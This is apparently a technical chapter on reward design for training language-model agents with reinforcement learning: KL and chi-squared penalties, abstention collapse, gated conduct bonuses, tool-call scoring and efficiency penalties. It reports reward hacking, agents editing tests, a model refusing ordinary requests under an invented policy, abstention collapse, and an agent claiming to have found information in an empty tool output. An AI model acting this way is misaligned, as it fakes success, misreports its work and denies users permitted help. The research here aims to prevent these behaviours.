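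The second change is to replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_i P(i)^2/Q(i) - 1$. Making a one-in-1,000 action certain gives a chi-squared divergence of 999, and making a one-in-a-million action certain gives 999,999. Even the square roots of these, 32 and 1,000, are far larger than the corresponding KL divergences of 6.9 and 13.8 nats.

In the heavy-tailed example above, as the threshold rises from 10 to 100 to 10,000, the KL divergence shrinks, but the chi-squared divergence grows from about 10 to 100 to 10,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to occupancy measures does not fix KL itself, because their theorem applies there too. The protection in this example comes from the proposal's use of chi-squared divergence.

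The method assumes that the measured reward has a known correlation $r$ with the true reward under the reference policy. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the penalty's strength is then the standard deviation of the measured reward times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The value of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.44 when $r$ is 0.9 and 0.87 when $r$ is 0.5. The resulting objective gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward.

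Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalising divergence in occupancy gave higher true reward than penalising divergence in action probabilities in every benchmark environment they tested, all of which were designed to elicit reward hacking. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive to the choice of coefficient than KL penalties. Estimating occupancy divergence requires an additional network trained to distinguish the two policies' states, which adds a source of error.

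All these penalties rely on a good reference policy, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) point out in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method corrects the reward instead. It uses human comparisons between rollouts from the trained policy and a reference policy to lower the reward for steps that the original reward function scored too highly. The reference policy can be mediocre, because it only has to provide a useful contrast. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives they tested.

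### Experiments with stronger penalties

The standard experiment on this question is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward function as the true goal and trained policies on a simpler imitation of it. Cohen and colleagues explain that true reward rose and then fell, following a roughly quadratic curve, as the policy moved away from its starting point. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve true reward.

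Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to imitate the 0 to 9 scores given by the open model gpt-oss-120b, then used these judges to train other models with GRPO. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually scored close to the maximum with their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

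One study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the largest non-reasoning judge in the study, using KL penalty coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every value. The test covered only one judge and one starting model, on single-turn instructions without tools, but the range includes most coefficients that developers use.

When the Llama model was trained with a judge that reasons before scoring and no KL penalty, it learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that forbade them, and praise its own refusal. For example, it refused to write a 350-word essay on good habits. Even the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores, so its scores would not have revealed the problem.

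The penalty worked better in other experiments. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a small language model judging the answers. True accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without a penalty but rose to 55.5 percent with a tuned one. The judge was also given the correct answers, so a model that stayed near its starting point could still earn reward by solving the problems correctly.

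A penalty can also preserve errors that training would have removed. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. They could calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each question, the answer-checking program also accepted one particular wrong answer.

The KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between answers that earn the same reward. If the reference gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time and a wrong answer that earns the same reward 10 percent of the time, the optimum at $\beta = 0.3$ raises these rates to 77 and 19 percent.

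Real training departed from this ratio because the questions shared weights. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, training penalised it on the other 63 and almost eliminated it. Raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed that benefit, and mean true accuracy over ten runs fell from 0.978 to 0.821.

When the same wrong answer worked on every question, its share of accepted responses in GRPO runs rose 66 percentage points above its starting level. A KL penalty towards the starting model would help in that case. For a coding agent, editing the test file is this kind of exploit, because it works on almost any task.

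Li and colleagues suggest fixing such shared errors first. They compared two repairs to the checking program that removed equal numbers of wrongly accepted answers. Fixing the widely shared error gave true accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the scattered ones at the learning rate they selected, and 38 points higher at three times that rate. These results come from a toy model in which they planted the errors, so the sizes of the differences are weak evidence about larger agents.

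### When abstaining is an action

Training an agent to admit ignorance can make the penalty lose almost all its force, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action*. They studied a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. It gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away $\lambda$ points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, answering has an expected score of

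$$m = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

A model that maximised its expected score would therefore answer whenever $q$ exceeded $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 4.5$, that threshold is 82 percent.

Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is an internal score that training adjusts. The expected reward is $\sigma(v)m$, and its gradient is $\sigma'(v)m$, where $\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$. The gradient of the KL divergence on this choice is $\sigma'(v)(v-v_0)$, where $v_0$ is the reference model's score. Combining the two gives the total push on $v$:

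$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ multiplies both terms and approaches zero as the model stops answering. The table shows this for a question that the model would get right 90 percent of the time, with $\lambda = 4.5$ and a reference that answers 88 percent of the time. The last two columns omit the factor $\beta$.

| Current probability of answering | Push towards answering from the reward | Push from the usual KL penalty | Push from KL with the reference first |
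|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.0011 | 0.88 |

The previous section showed that the usual KL penalty weakens as a habit disappears. Che and colleagues add that the reward's effect weakens by the same factor, so neither can quickly bring the habit back.

The reward favours answering this question, so if each question had its own score $v$, the model would keep answering it. But the model can stop answering it when questions share the parameters that control whether to answer. Suppose half the questions have a 90 percent chance of a correct answer and half have a 20 percent chance. Answering earns an average of 0.45 points on the first group and loses an average of 3.4 on the second. The average across both groups is −1.475, so training pushes the shared score down and the model stops answering both.

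The starting model's expected score is $0.88 \times (-1.475) = -1.30$, while complete silence scores 0 and has a KL divergence of 2.1 nats from the starting model. Even after the KL penalty, silence beats the starting policy unless $\beta$ is above about 0.61, and Che and colleagues put typical coefficients between 0.001 and 0.05. Answering only the first group would score higher still, at 0.225, but the model's gradients have nearly vanished by the time it could learn to separate the groups.

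Che and colleagues proved that this collapse needs all of the conditions in the example: the model can choose to abstain during training, answering everything loses points on average, and the questions share a limited signal of confidence. During the collapse, average reward climbs towards zero, with the gap shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after training time $t$, so a developer watching the reward would see steady improvement. GRPO's normalisation makes the collapse worse by erasing the size of the penalty for wrong answers, as a later section explains.

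#### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, without tools. The model had to begin each response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

On 500 held-out questions that the model usually answered correctly, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had kept the knowledge and had only become less likely to answer.

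A control experiment removed the reward signal from the difficult questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median probability of answering stayed at 1.000 in all three runs, which shows that the difficult questions caused the collapse. At the end of a collapsed run, the reward gradient measured zero and the KL gradient was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the matching control run, the reward gradient was 108.

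A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed silent for about 6,000 more, and then recovered, with a median probability of 1.0 but a mean of only 0.65. Collapse is therefore not always permanent, but few developers would continue a run that long hoping it would recover.

#### Reporting confidence instead

The repair removes abstaining from training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence $c$, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. The reward is

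$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, called the Brier score, is smallest on average when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. Its gradient is $2(q-c)$. If the model reports 10 percent confidence when its true chance is 70 percent, the push is 1.2, and no vanishing factor shrinks it.

The weight $\alpha$ on correct answers has to exceed 1. Without that term, an honest model that is right 30 percent of the time gets an average reward of 0.79, while one that always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the honest model averages 1.39 and the other still gets 1, so improving the answers increases the reward.

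In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of questions answered from 47 percent to about 80 percent and accuracy from 43 to 69 percent. The average squared error in confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single seven-billion-parameter run ended with 98 percent of questions answered and 94 percent accuracy. However, Che and colleagues used a small trained component to read the model's confidence from its internal activations. They did not test confidence stated in words, which would be easier to use in an agent.

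Other researchers have trained models with this kind of scoring rule without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues note that two such studies used $\lambda = 1$, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, and probably trained on questions where answering earned a positive score on average. A developer can check this before training by scoring the starting model under the planned rule with abstention turned off. If the average is negative, the conditions for collapse may be present. The experiments do not cover refusals in free text, where the model has no fixed point at which it chooses between answering and refusing.

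#### The opposite direction of KL

Putting the reference first changes the outcome because the penalty's push stays near 0.88 while the reward's push shrinks (last column of the earlier table), so the two must balance before the answer rate reaches zero. If one shared score governed every question in the example, they would balance at an answer rate of about 0.6 percent when $\beta = 0.01$. With the usual direction, Che and colleagues estimate a floor on the answer rate of about $10^{-13}$ at that $\beta$.

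An answer rate of 0.6 percent is still useless to a user, but it leaves some answers for training to reinforce. GRPO's usual k3 penalty in the loss also follows this direction, so it might also keep the answer rate from falling to zero, though with the noise described in the previous section. Che and colleagues did not test that penalty.

### Changing the update instead of the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. Their idea is that true quality should not change much between similar responses. If a small change to the policy changes the measured reward sharply, the reward is probably wrong there. They therefore maximise

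$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the second term, which favours policies whose reward is insensitive to small changes in the weights. To estimate its gradient, the trainer calculates the ordinary gradient, moves the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and compares the two. It reuses the same rollouts, so the extra cost is small. In one set of mathematics runs, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the rollouts took 7.4 seconds.

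The table compares the methods on Qwen2.5 models. The first row gives the share of responses that a judge preferred to a reference response, and the other rows give accuracy.

| Training task and model size | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, answers checked by rule, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
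| GSM8K, answers checked by rule, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| GSM8K, answers scored by a judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K, answers scored by a judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The 0.5B figures are averages over three runs. The KL penalty helped where a model supplied the reward and lowered accuracy where a rule checked the answer, which fits the previous section's argument for dropping the penalty.

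Resetting the reference policy gave some of the same benefit. On a summarisation task, resets raised the share of preferred summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a model with one billion parameters, but made no difference for the strongest of the four models tested. As the previous section showed, repeated resets have the same theoretical optimum as a weaker penalty, but Ackermann and colleagues could not match the resets by weakening the penalty, so the gain must come from the path that training takes. The fall in the reward's sensitivity mentioned in that section came late in each round, after the reward had stopped rising.

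Gradient regularisation has no reference policy, so it does not directly protect supervised habits. In the GSM8K runs, it improved accuracy but slightly reduced the model's adherence to the required format. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a reward can be wrong over a wide, flat region, where gradient regularisation could make reward hacking worse.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report such a failure in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a deliberate loophole in the prompt. With ordinary reinforcement learning and a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model was exploiting the loophole within about 50 updates. Gradient regularisation delayed the damage but did not prevent it.

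The paper's own method limits the directions in which training can change the model's weights. It first trains the model briefly on clean supervised examples, then uses singular value decomposition to split the resulting change in each weight matrix into directions ordered by size. It keeps the largest few and projects every later gradient onto them, scaling the part along each direction in proportion to that direction's size. If it kept three directions with sizes of 6, 3 and 1, the scaling factors would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the reward on versions of the problems without the loophole.

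| Method | Highest value | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection onto 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection onto 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection onto 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Deng and colleagues call this a preliminary study. They report that projection onto 5 or 10 directions kept the model from exploiting the loophole for 200 updates, and projection onto a single direction did so for all 400 updates of the run. The table may overstate how well the 5- and 10-direction versions work, because its figures stop after two passes. That is about 190 updates if the stated batch size counts rollouts, near the end of the period in which those versions prevented the exploit.

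The method needs clean examples, which a developer with a supervised tool-use dataset already has. The projection restricts the directions in which the weights can move but still allows movement backwards along them, so reinforcement learning could undo a supervised habit by reversing the change that created it. Deng and colleagues measured reward hacking on mathematics problems, and neither they nor Ackermann and colleagues tested whether an agent kept its tool use or its refusals.

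## Does it help to reward good conduct only when the task succeeds?

A KL penalty applies to everything an agent does. A developer who wants to preserve particular habits can instead add terms to the reward, such as a bonus for citing a source or a penalty for repeating a search.

The simplest design adds rewards for good conduct to the score for the answer. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each of three kinds of good conduct adds 0.4. A wrong answer with all three bonuses then scores 1.2, more than the 1.0 for a correct answer with none. A gated reward gives the bonuses only when the answer is correct, so the wrong answer scores 0. The table shows the GRPO advantages when both answers are in a group of four rollouts.

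| Rollout | Additive reward | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, three bonuses | 2.2 | +1.41 | 2.2 | +1.55 |
| Wrong, three bonuses | 1.2 | +0.13 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Correct, no bonuses | 1.0 | −0.13 | 1.0 | +0.22 |
| Wrong, no bonuses | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.88 |

The additive reward makes the well-behaved wrong answer more likely and the plain correct answer less likely. Giving the bonuses only for correct answers reverses both effects. Smaller bonuses would also rank the plain correct answer above the well-behaved wrong one, since three bonuses of 0.2 add up to less than the reward for a correct answer. But in a group with no correct answers, the advantages would still depend only on conduct.

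A gate that gives conduct bonuses only when the task succeeds discourages an agent from trading accuracy for conduct, but does not prevent it. Suppose a way of working earns bonuses of $b$ but lowers accuracy from $q$ to $q'$. With an additive reward, the change raises the expected reward if $b > q - q'$. With a gate, the expected reward goes from $q$ to $q'(1+b)$, which is an increase if $b > (q-q')/q'$. If accuracy falls from 60 to 40 percent, the bonuses must exceed 0.2 without the gate and 0.5 with it. Bonuses totalling 1.2 are well above both thresholds, so their size matters even with a gate.

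### A hard gate on tool selection

A hard gate is a switch. With $C$ for correctness, $T$ for conduct and $\lambda$ for the weight on conduct, the reward is

$$R = C + \mathbf{1}[C>0]\,\lambda T$$

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *PRIOR*, used this design in *OPENREWARD* to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO. The model had to judge which of two long answers was better, and could first search Wikipedia, research papers or medical literature. $C$ was 1 if it picked the better answer, $T$ measured whether it chose suitable tools, and $\lambda$ was 0.5.

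Removing the gate made the model search excessively in both training and tests. The team thinks this probably happened because the model earned substantial credit for choosing the right tool even when its judgement was wrong. When only correctness was rewarded, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided its tools and became noticeably less accurate. Doubling $\lambda$ made no statistically significant difference. The evidence on searching is qualitative, because the team plotted training reward in the ablation but described the searching in words.

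The result for correctness alone is surprising because the tools were so useful. The fully trained model averaged 91.3 percent on three test sets, while RM-R1, a judge without tools, reached 68.0 percent after further training on the same data. One possible explanation, based on the selection equation, is that an agent can abandon a tool before learning to use it well. The conduct term keeps the agent calling the tool long enough to improve.

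Rewarding good conduct only when the answer is right also suits this task because it has two possible answers. Even a guess is right about half the time, so the model earns reward for conduct from the start of training.

### Gates inside a tool call

A gate can also apply within a single tool call. Training data for tool use often includes a reference call, which specifies the correct tool, the names of its arguments and their values. Qian and colleagues score these three parts separately and add them up:

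$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6\cdot\frac{r_{\text{name}} + r_{\text{keys}} + r_{\text{values}}}{S_{\max}} - 3$$

Here $r_{\text{name}}$ is the number of tool names that the predicted and reference calls share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. $r_{\text{keys}}$ is the same ratio for argument names in each reference call, and $r_{\text{values}}$ is the number of correct argument values. $S_{\max}$ is the highest possible total, so the result runs from −3 to 3. A correct format adds 1.

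*MATCH* makes each part a condition for the next. For one call, its score is

$$s = \mathbf{1}_{\text{name}}\big(0.4 + \mathbf{1}_{\text{keys}}\,(0.3 + 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{values}})\big)$$

where each indicator is 1 only if that part matches exactly. The next table applies both rules to an invented task whose reference call is forecast(city: Oslo, day: Friday).

| Predicted call | Additive score (−3 to 3) | *MATCH* score (0 to 1) |
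|---|---|---|
| forecast(city: Oslo, day: Friday) | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| forecast(city: Oslo, day: Monday) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| forecast(city: Bergen, day: Monday) | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| forecast(city: Oslo, date: Friday) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| history(city: Oslo, day: Friday) | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Under the additive rule, calling the wrong tool with matching arguments scores as well as calling the right tool with one wrong value. *MATCH* removes that credit, but it scores one wrong value the same as two. It also doesn't penalise extra calls and counts the best match, so an agent could raise its expected score by repeating a call with different guesses.

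*MATCH* combines this reward with a curriculum that selects training tasks near the model's current ability, plus some harder ones. Its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 4,000 examples that Qian and colleagues used. The table gives overall accuracy on API-Bank, a benchmark of dialogues that require tool calls, and on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The binary reward gives credit only for a completely correct response.

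| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 60.5% | 64.8% | 53.9% | 57.4% |
| Additive | 64.3% | 65.3% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Gated | 66.7% | 72.2% | 59.6% | 62.9% |

The gated reward did best in every column. Its lead over the additive reward was about two points on each benchmark without the curriculum, and rose to 6.9 points on API-Bank and 2.8 on BFCL with the curriculum. The smaller leads could be noise, because *MATCH* gives one figure per setting, with no spread across training runs, and API-Bank accuracy ranged from 69.3 to 72.5 percent when the three weights changed and the gate stayed the same.

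Apart from the gate, *MATCH* also requires exact matches where the additive rule gives partial credit. This probably put *MATCH* at a disadvantage. When Qian and colleagues required exact matches for tool and argument names but kept the additive structure, BFCL accuracy fell from 46.2 to 40.7 percent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Among models with three billion parameters, it fell from 44.1 to 39.8 percent for Llama and by about one point for Qwen. A single all-or-nothing reward lowered accuracy further in all three models.

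### A smooth gate in one search agent

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a four-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The book covers one practitioner's runs on a small budget, and Verma rates the strength of its evidence.

The agent's reward had five parts. The main one was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer's words match those of the correct answer. A grounding bonus rewarded overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls.

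Verma first added the five parts together. The agent gave exactly correct answers to about 26.8 percent of test questions at step 500 but only 19.9 percent at step 1,000, although by then the training score was about 0.50 and grounding had reached about 88 percent. Training collapsed at step 1,302, with responses reaching the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

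Verma's text describes the agent as searching heavily, but the results table records about one query per question at step 1,000. A single search fits the reward better, because it avoids most of the penalties and the agent can earn the grounding bonus by repeating words from whatever passage it retrieves.

Verma then replaced the sum with a gate:

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(\text{grounding bonus} - \text{penalties})$$

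where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The product $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is a function called SiLU or Swish. It equals 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. According to Verma, the agent stopped gaining reward by getting worse at the task, and its best results came from versions with this gate.

A smooth gate is useful because it gives partly correct answers some credit for conduct. Verma argues instead that it keeps the reward differentiable, which a hard gate would not, but this argument is mistaken for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The sigmoid contributes little, since $\sigma(F_1)$ only rises from 0.50 to 0.73 as $F_1$ goes from 0 to 1. Multiplying the conduct terms by $F_1$ directly would probably work much the same.

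Verma tested the design by removing parts of it.

| Version | Outcome | Verma's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapse and excessive tool calls, stopped near step 600 | Strong |
| All five parts, no gate | No outright collapse, but worse or declining results | Strong |
| Constant gate | Worst of the structural changes | Strong |
| Gate, but without Clip-Cov, a method for stabilising entropy | No collapse, but erratic results | Strong |
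| No grounding bonus | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Moderate |
| No penalty for tool calls | Paused near step 250 | Weak |
| No penalty for repeated searches | Not yet run | None |

In the second row, however, a run without the gate did not collapse, and Verma concludes that the gate improves training but is not needed to prevent collapse. The best agent also used Clip-Cov, so its results can't be credited to the gate alone.

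Verma's agent spammed tool calls when all the conduct terms were removed together. The run that would have tested the tool-call penalty alone was paused. *OPENREWARD* found the opposite problem, too little searching, when it rewarded only correctness. The two results are compatible because a correctness reward sets no target for the number of searches. Extra searches occasionally helped Verma's agent and rarely hurt it, so their number could drift upwards.

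The accuracy figures are also uncertain. Early in the project, Verma compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each benchmark, so each score had a margin of error of about 16 points. The book does not give the number of questions used to measure the fall from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. If the figures came from six sets of 36 questions, each average would have a margin of about six points. Two later tests with 500 questions per benchmark gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 percent for what should have been the same model, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. By the book's estimate, confirming a five-point difference between two training methods would take about 16 runs of each.

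In a separate comparison, the agent averaged 28.2 percent on six benchmarks, while the published three-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent averaged 33.9 percent. Search-R1 was trained with an effective batch about eight times as large, so the gap does not show that the gated reward was worse. Some of Verma's largest gains came from changes other than the reward. For example, letting the agent take four turns raised accuracy by about 15 points on questions that need several searches.

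### When the gate gives no guidance

A gate teaches nothing about conduct if it almost never opens. Suppose one rollout in a group of $G$ succeeds and earns a reward of $r$, while the rest earn 0. The mean is $r/G$ and the standard deviation is $r\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the success has an advantage of

$$\frac{r - r/G}{r\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, the only successful rollout has an advantage of 2.65 whether it earned 1.0 for a plain correct answer or 2.2 with every bonus, because its reward $r$ cancels out. With a hard gate, the conduct terms therefore have no effect unless at least two rollouts in the group succeed and differ in conduct.

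| Success rate | Chance of at least two successes in eight rollouts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 1% | 0.3% |

Verma gives the same warning in general terms and recommends supervised training, partial credit or easier tasks first. The same problem may also explain why the gate in *MATCH* helped more with the curriculum, which favours tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

Failed rollouts get no guidance on conduct, even when the agent often succeeds. Under Verma's formula, an answer with an F1 of 0 scores 0 whether the agent searched once or repeated the same search twenty times. The penalties apply only to answers that are at least partly right, and if they are too large, a right answer can score lower than a completely wrong one. For example, a perfect answer with no grounding bonus would score below 0 if its penalties exceeded 1.37. A developer who wants to prevent malformed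 calls in every rollout should apply that penalty whether or not the task succeeds. *MATCH* does this with its format score.

The gate also relies on the correctness check. In the earlier rugby example, the wrong answer "North Queensland" has an F1 of 0.8 against "North Queensland Cowboys". That opens Verma's gate to 0.55, three-quarters of the way to its maximum. A coding agent that edits the tests until they pass would fully open a hard gate and receive every bonus for good conduct.

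Rewarding good conduct only when the task succeeds also rules out any bonus for admitting that a task is impossible or for refusing a harmful request, because a check for a correct answer counts these responses as failures. The developer would have to count them as successes or reward them without requiring success.

### Tool calls made for appearance

An agent can also earn the tool-use bonus with a call that contributed nothing to its correct answer. For example, it might make a plausible search but answer from memory.

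In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking. They define it as earning a high reward through correctly formatted calls and correct answers while the reasoning does not depend on what the tools return. Their research agents were built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and could use sources including web search, a web browser and a knowledge graph.

DeepResearcher+, a comparison agent trained with rewards only for format and correct answers, made 94.6 percent of its calls to web search and 3.2 percent to the browser, although reading a page in full is often the natural next step after finding it. This imbalance is weak evidence of reward hacking, since web search may simply be the most useful tool. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the text of a tool's output with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, an agent trained with the same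 kind of reward, wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. Ma and colleagues report that this happened consistently, but they give only one example and no rate.

Their remedy requires the agent to begin each step after a tool call by stating whether the output was helpful and citing the passages it relied on. The reward then has three parts:

- **Citation.** Each step earns +1 if the statement has the right form, agrees with itself and cites passages that exist, and −1 otherwise.
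- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The trainer replaces cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the agent's probability of calling the output helpful falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the agent had called the output unhelpful, the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage, and the probability should rise.
- **Answer.** This is $\alpha S + (1-\alpha)C$, where $S$ is another model's score for how well the cited passages support the answer and $C$ is correctness. The weight $\alpha$ falls as the agent becomes more accurate.

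The total is the average of the three parts, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. A wrong answer can therefore still earn a positive reward. For example, at a late stage of training with $\alpha = 0.1$, a wrong answer fully supported by its citations could score $(1 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 = 0.6$, while a correct answer from memory without tools would score $(0 + 0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.3$. A correct answer with the same evidence would score 0.9. The reward favours an agent that follows misleading evidence over one that answers correctly from memory, which is reasonable if users need to check the sources.

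This did not reduce accuracy. As graded by a model, the agent averaged 67.4 percent on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 60.2 percent for DeepResearcher+. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool, its score on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the new agent had first received supervised training on sessions written by GPT-5. Ma and colleagues also found that removing the support score $S$ from their method made training unstable and often led to collapse.

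The evidence checks also have a gap, because the sensitivity test measures the agent's verdict on a passage, not its answer. An agent could judge every passage accurately, cite the right ones and still answer from memory, as long as the passages happened to support that answer.

### Habits the reward does not name

Reward terms for good conduct, whether or not they depend on task success, protect only the behaviour they describe. They do not compare the agent with its supervised checkpoint, so an agent could earn every bonus while the rest of its behaviour changed completely.

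Qian and colleagues found that rewarding one behaviour can damage another. They added a bonus for longer reasoning, which reached its maximum at 512 tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model then correctly handled only 4.5 percent of questions with no suitable tool, down from 56.4 percent, and its overall accuracy fell from 46.2 to 33.2 percent. The damage was smaller in the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama model improved slightly. The bonus was added whether or not the tool call was correct, but giving it only for correct calls would still have rewarded longer reasoning in those cases.

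The model's tendency to leave unsuitable tools alone also shifted in the *MATCH* experiments, although they updated the model only on tasks that required a tool call and no reward directly scored that decision. With the curriculum, the model correctly left unsuitable tools alone 80.4 percent of the time under the gated reward, 79.5 percent under the additive reward and 62.9 percent under the binary reward.

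*MATCH* and *OPENREWARD* both kept a separate KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which is too small to preserve a habit that greatly reduces reward. Both started reinforcement learning from a general instruction-following model, so there were no supervised tool habits to preserve. Ma and colleagues started from a supervised checkpoint. They discuss its accuracy, which averaged 41.9 percent before reinforcement learning and 67.4 percent after, but not whether the agent kept the habits it had learned from the example sessions.

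## What happens to a penalty when attempts are scored against one another?

A developer who wants an agent to make fewer tool calls could subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call subtracts 0.05. An easy question solved with two calls scores 0.9, but a hard one solved with 25 calls scores −0.25, which is worse than the 0 for an immediate wrong guess. Applying the penalty only to correct answers would not help, because the wrong guess would still score 0. With a fixed penalty, the agent learns to give up on the tasks that most need tools.

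Designers often use a group-relative penalty, which compares each rollout with others for the same task. If the fewest calls in any successful attempt at a hard question was 20, an attempt that took 22 should receive only a small penalty.

### The cheapest success as the standard

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, trained web research agents with a penalty of this kind. Their reward multiplies three factors:

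$$R = r_{\text{correct}}\cdot r_{\text{tool}}\cdot r_{\text{length}}$$

The first factor is a hard correctness gate, equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the second, the trainer finds $C_{\min}$, the fewest tool calls in any successful rollout of the group. It then works out how far a rollout with $C$ calls exceeds that number, and turns the excess into a multiplier:

$$\delta = \frac{C - C_{\min}}{C_{\min}+\epsilon}, \qquad r_{\text{tool}} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\delta}}$$

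The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The third factor applies the same formula to the number of tokens.

| Cheapest success | This rollout | Excess $\delta$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 calls | 4 calls | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 20 calls | 22 calls | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 20 calls | 40 calls | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 20 calls | 60 calls | 2.0 | 0.24 |

Two extra calls reduce the reward by 46 percent on the easy question and by 5 percent on the hard one. The multiplier stays between 0 and 1, so a correct answer never scores below a wrong one.

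The formula works poorly when one of the correct attempts used no tools. Xie and colleagues suggest adding an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ to the denominator, which gives a single call an excess of 100 million and a multiplier of zero. One lucky answer from memory would then give every correct answer that used a tool the same score as a wrong one. Adding 1 instead would avoid this.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tool calls. The first three benchmarks test web research and multi-step tool use, and HLE contains very hard exam questions.

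| Training | XBench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 74.0%, 13.4 | 30.9%, 65.5 | 66.5%, 24.5 | 25.9%, 27.9 |
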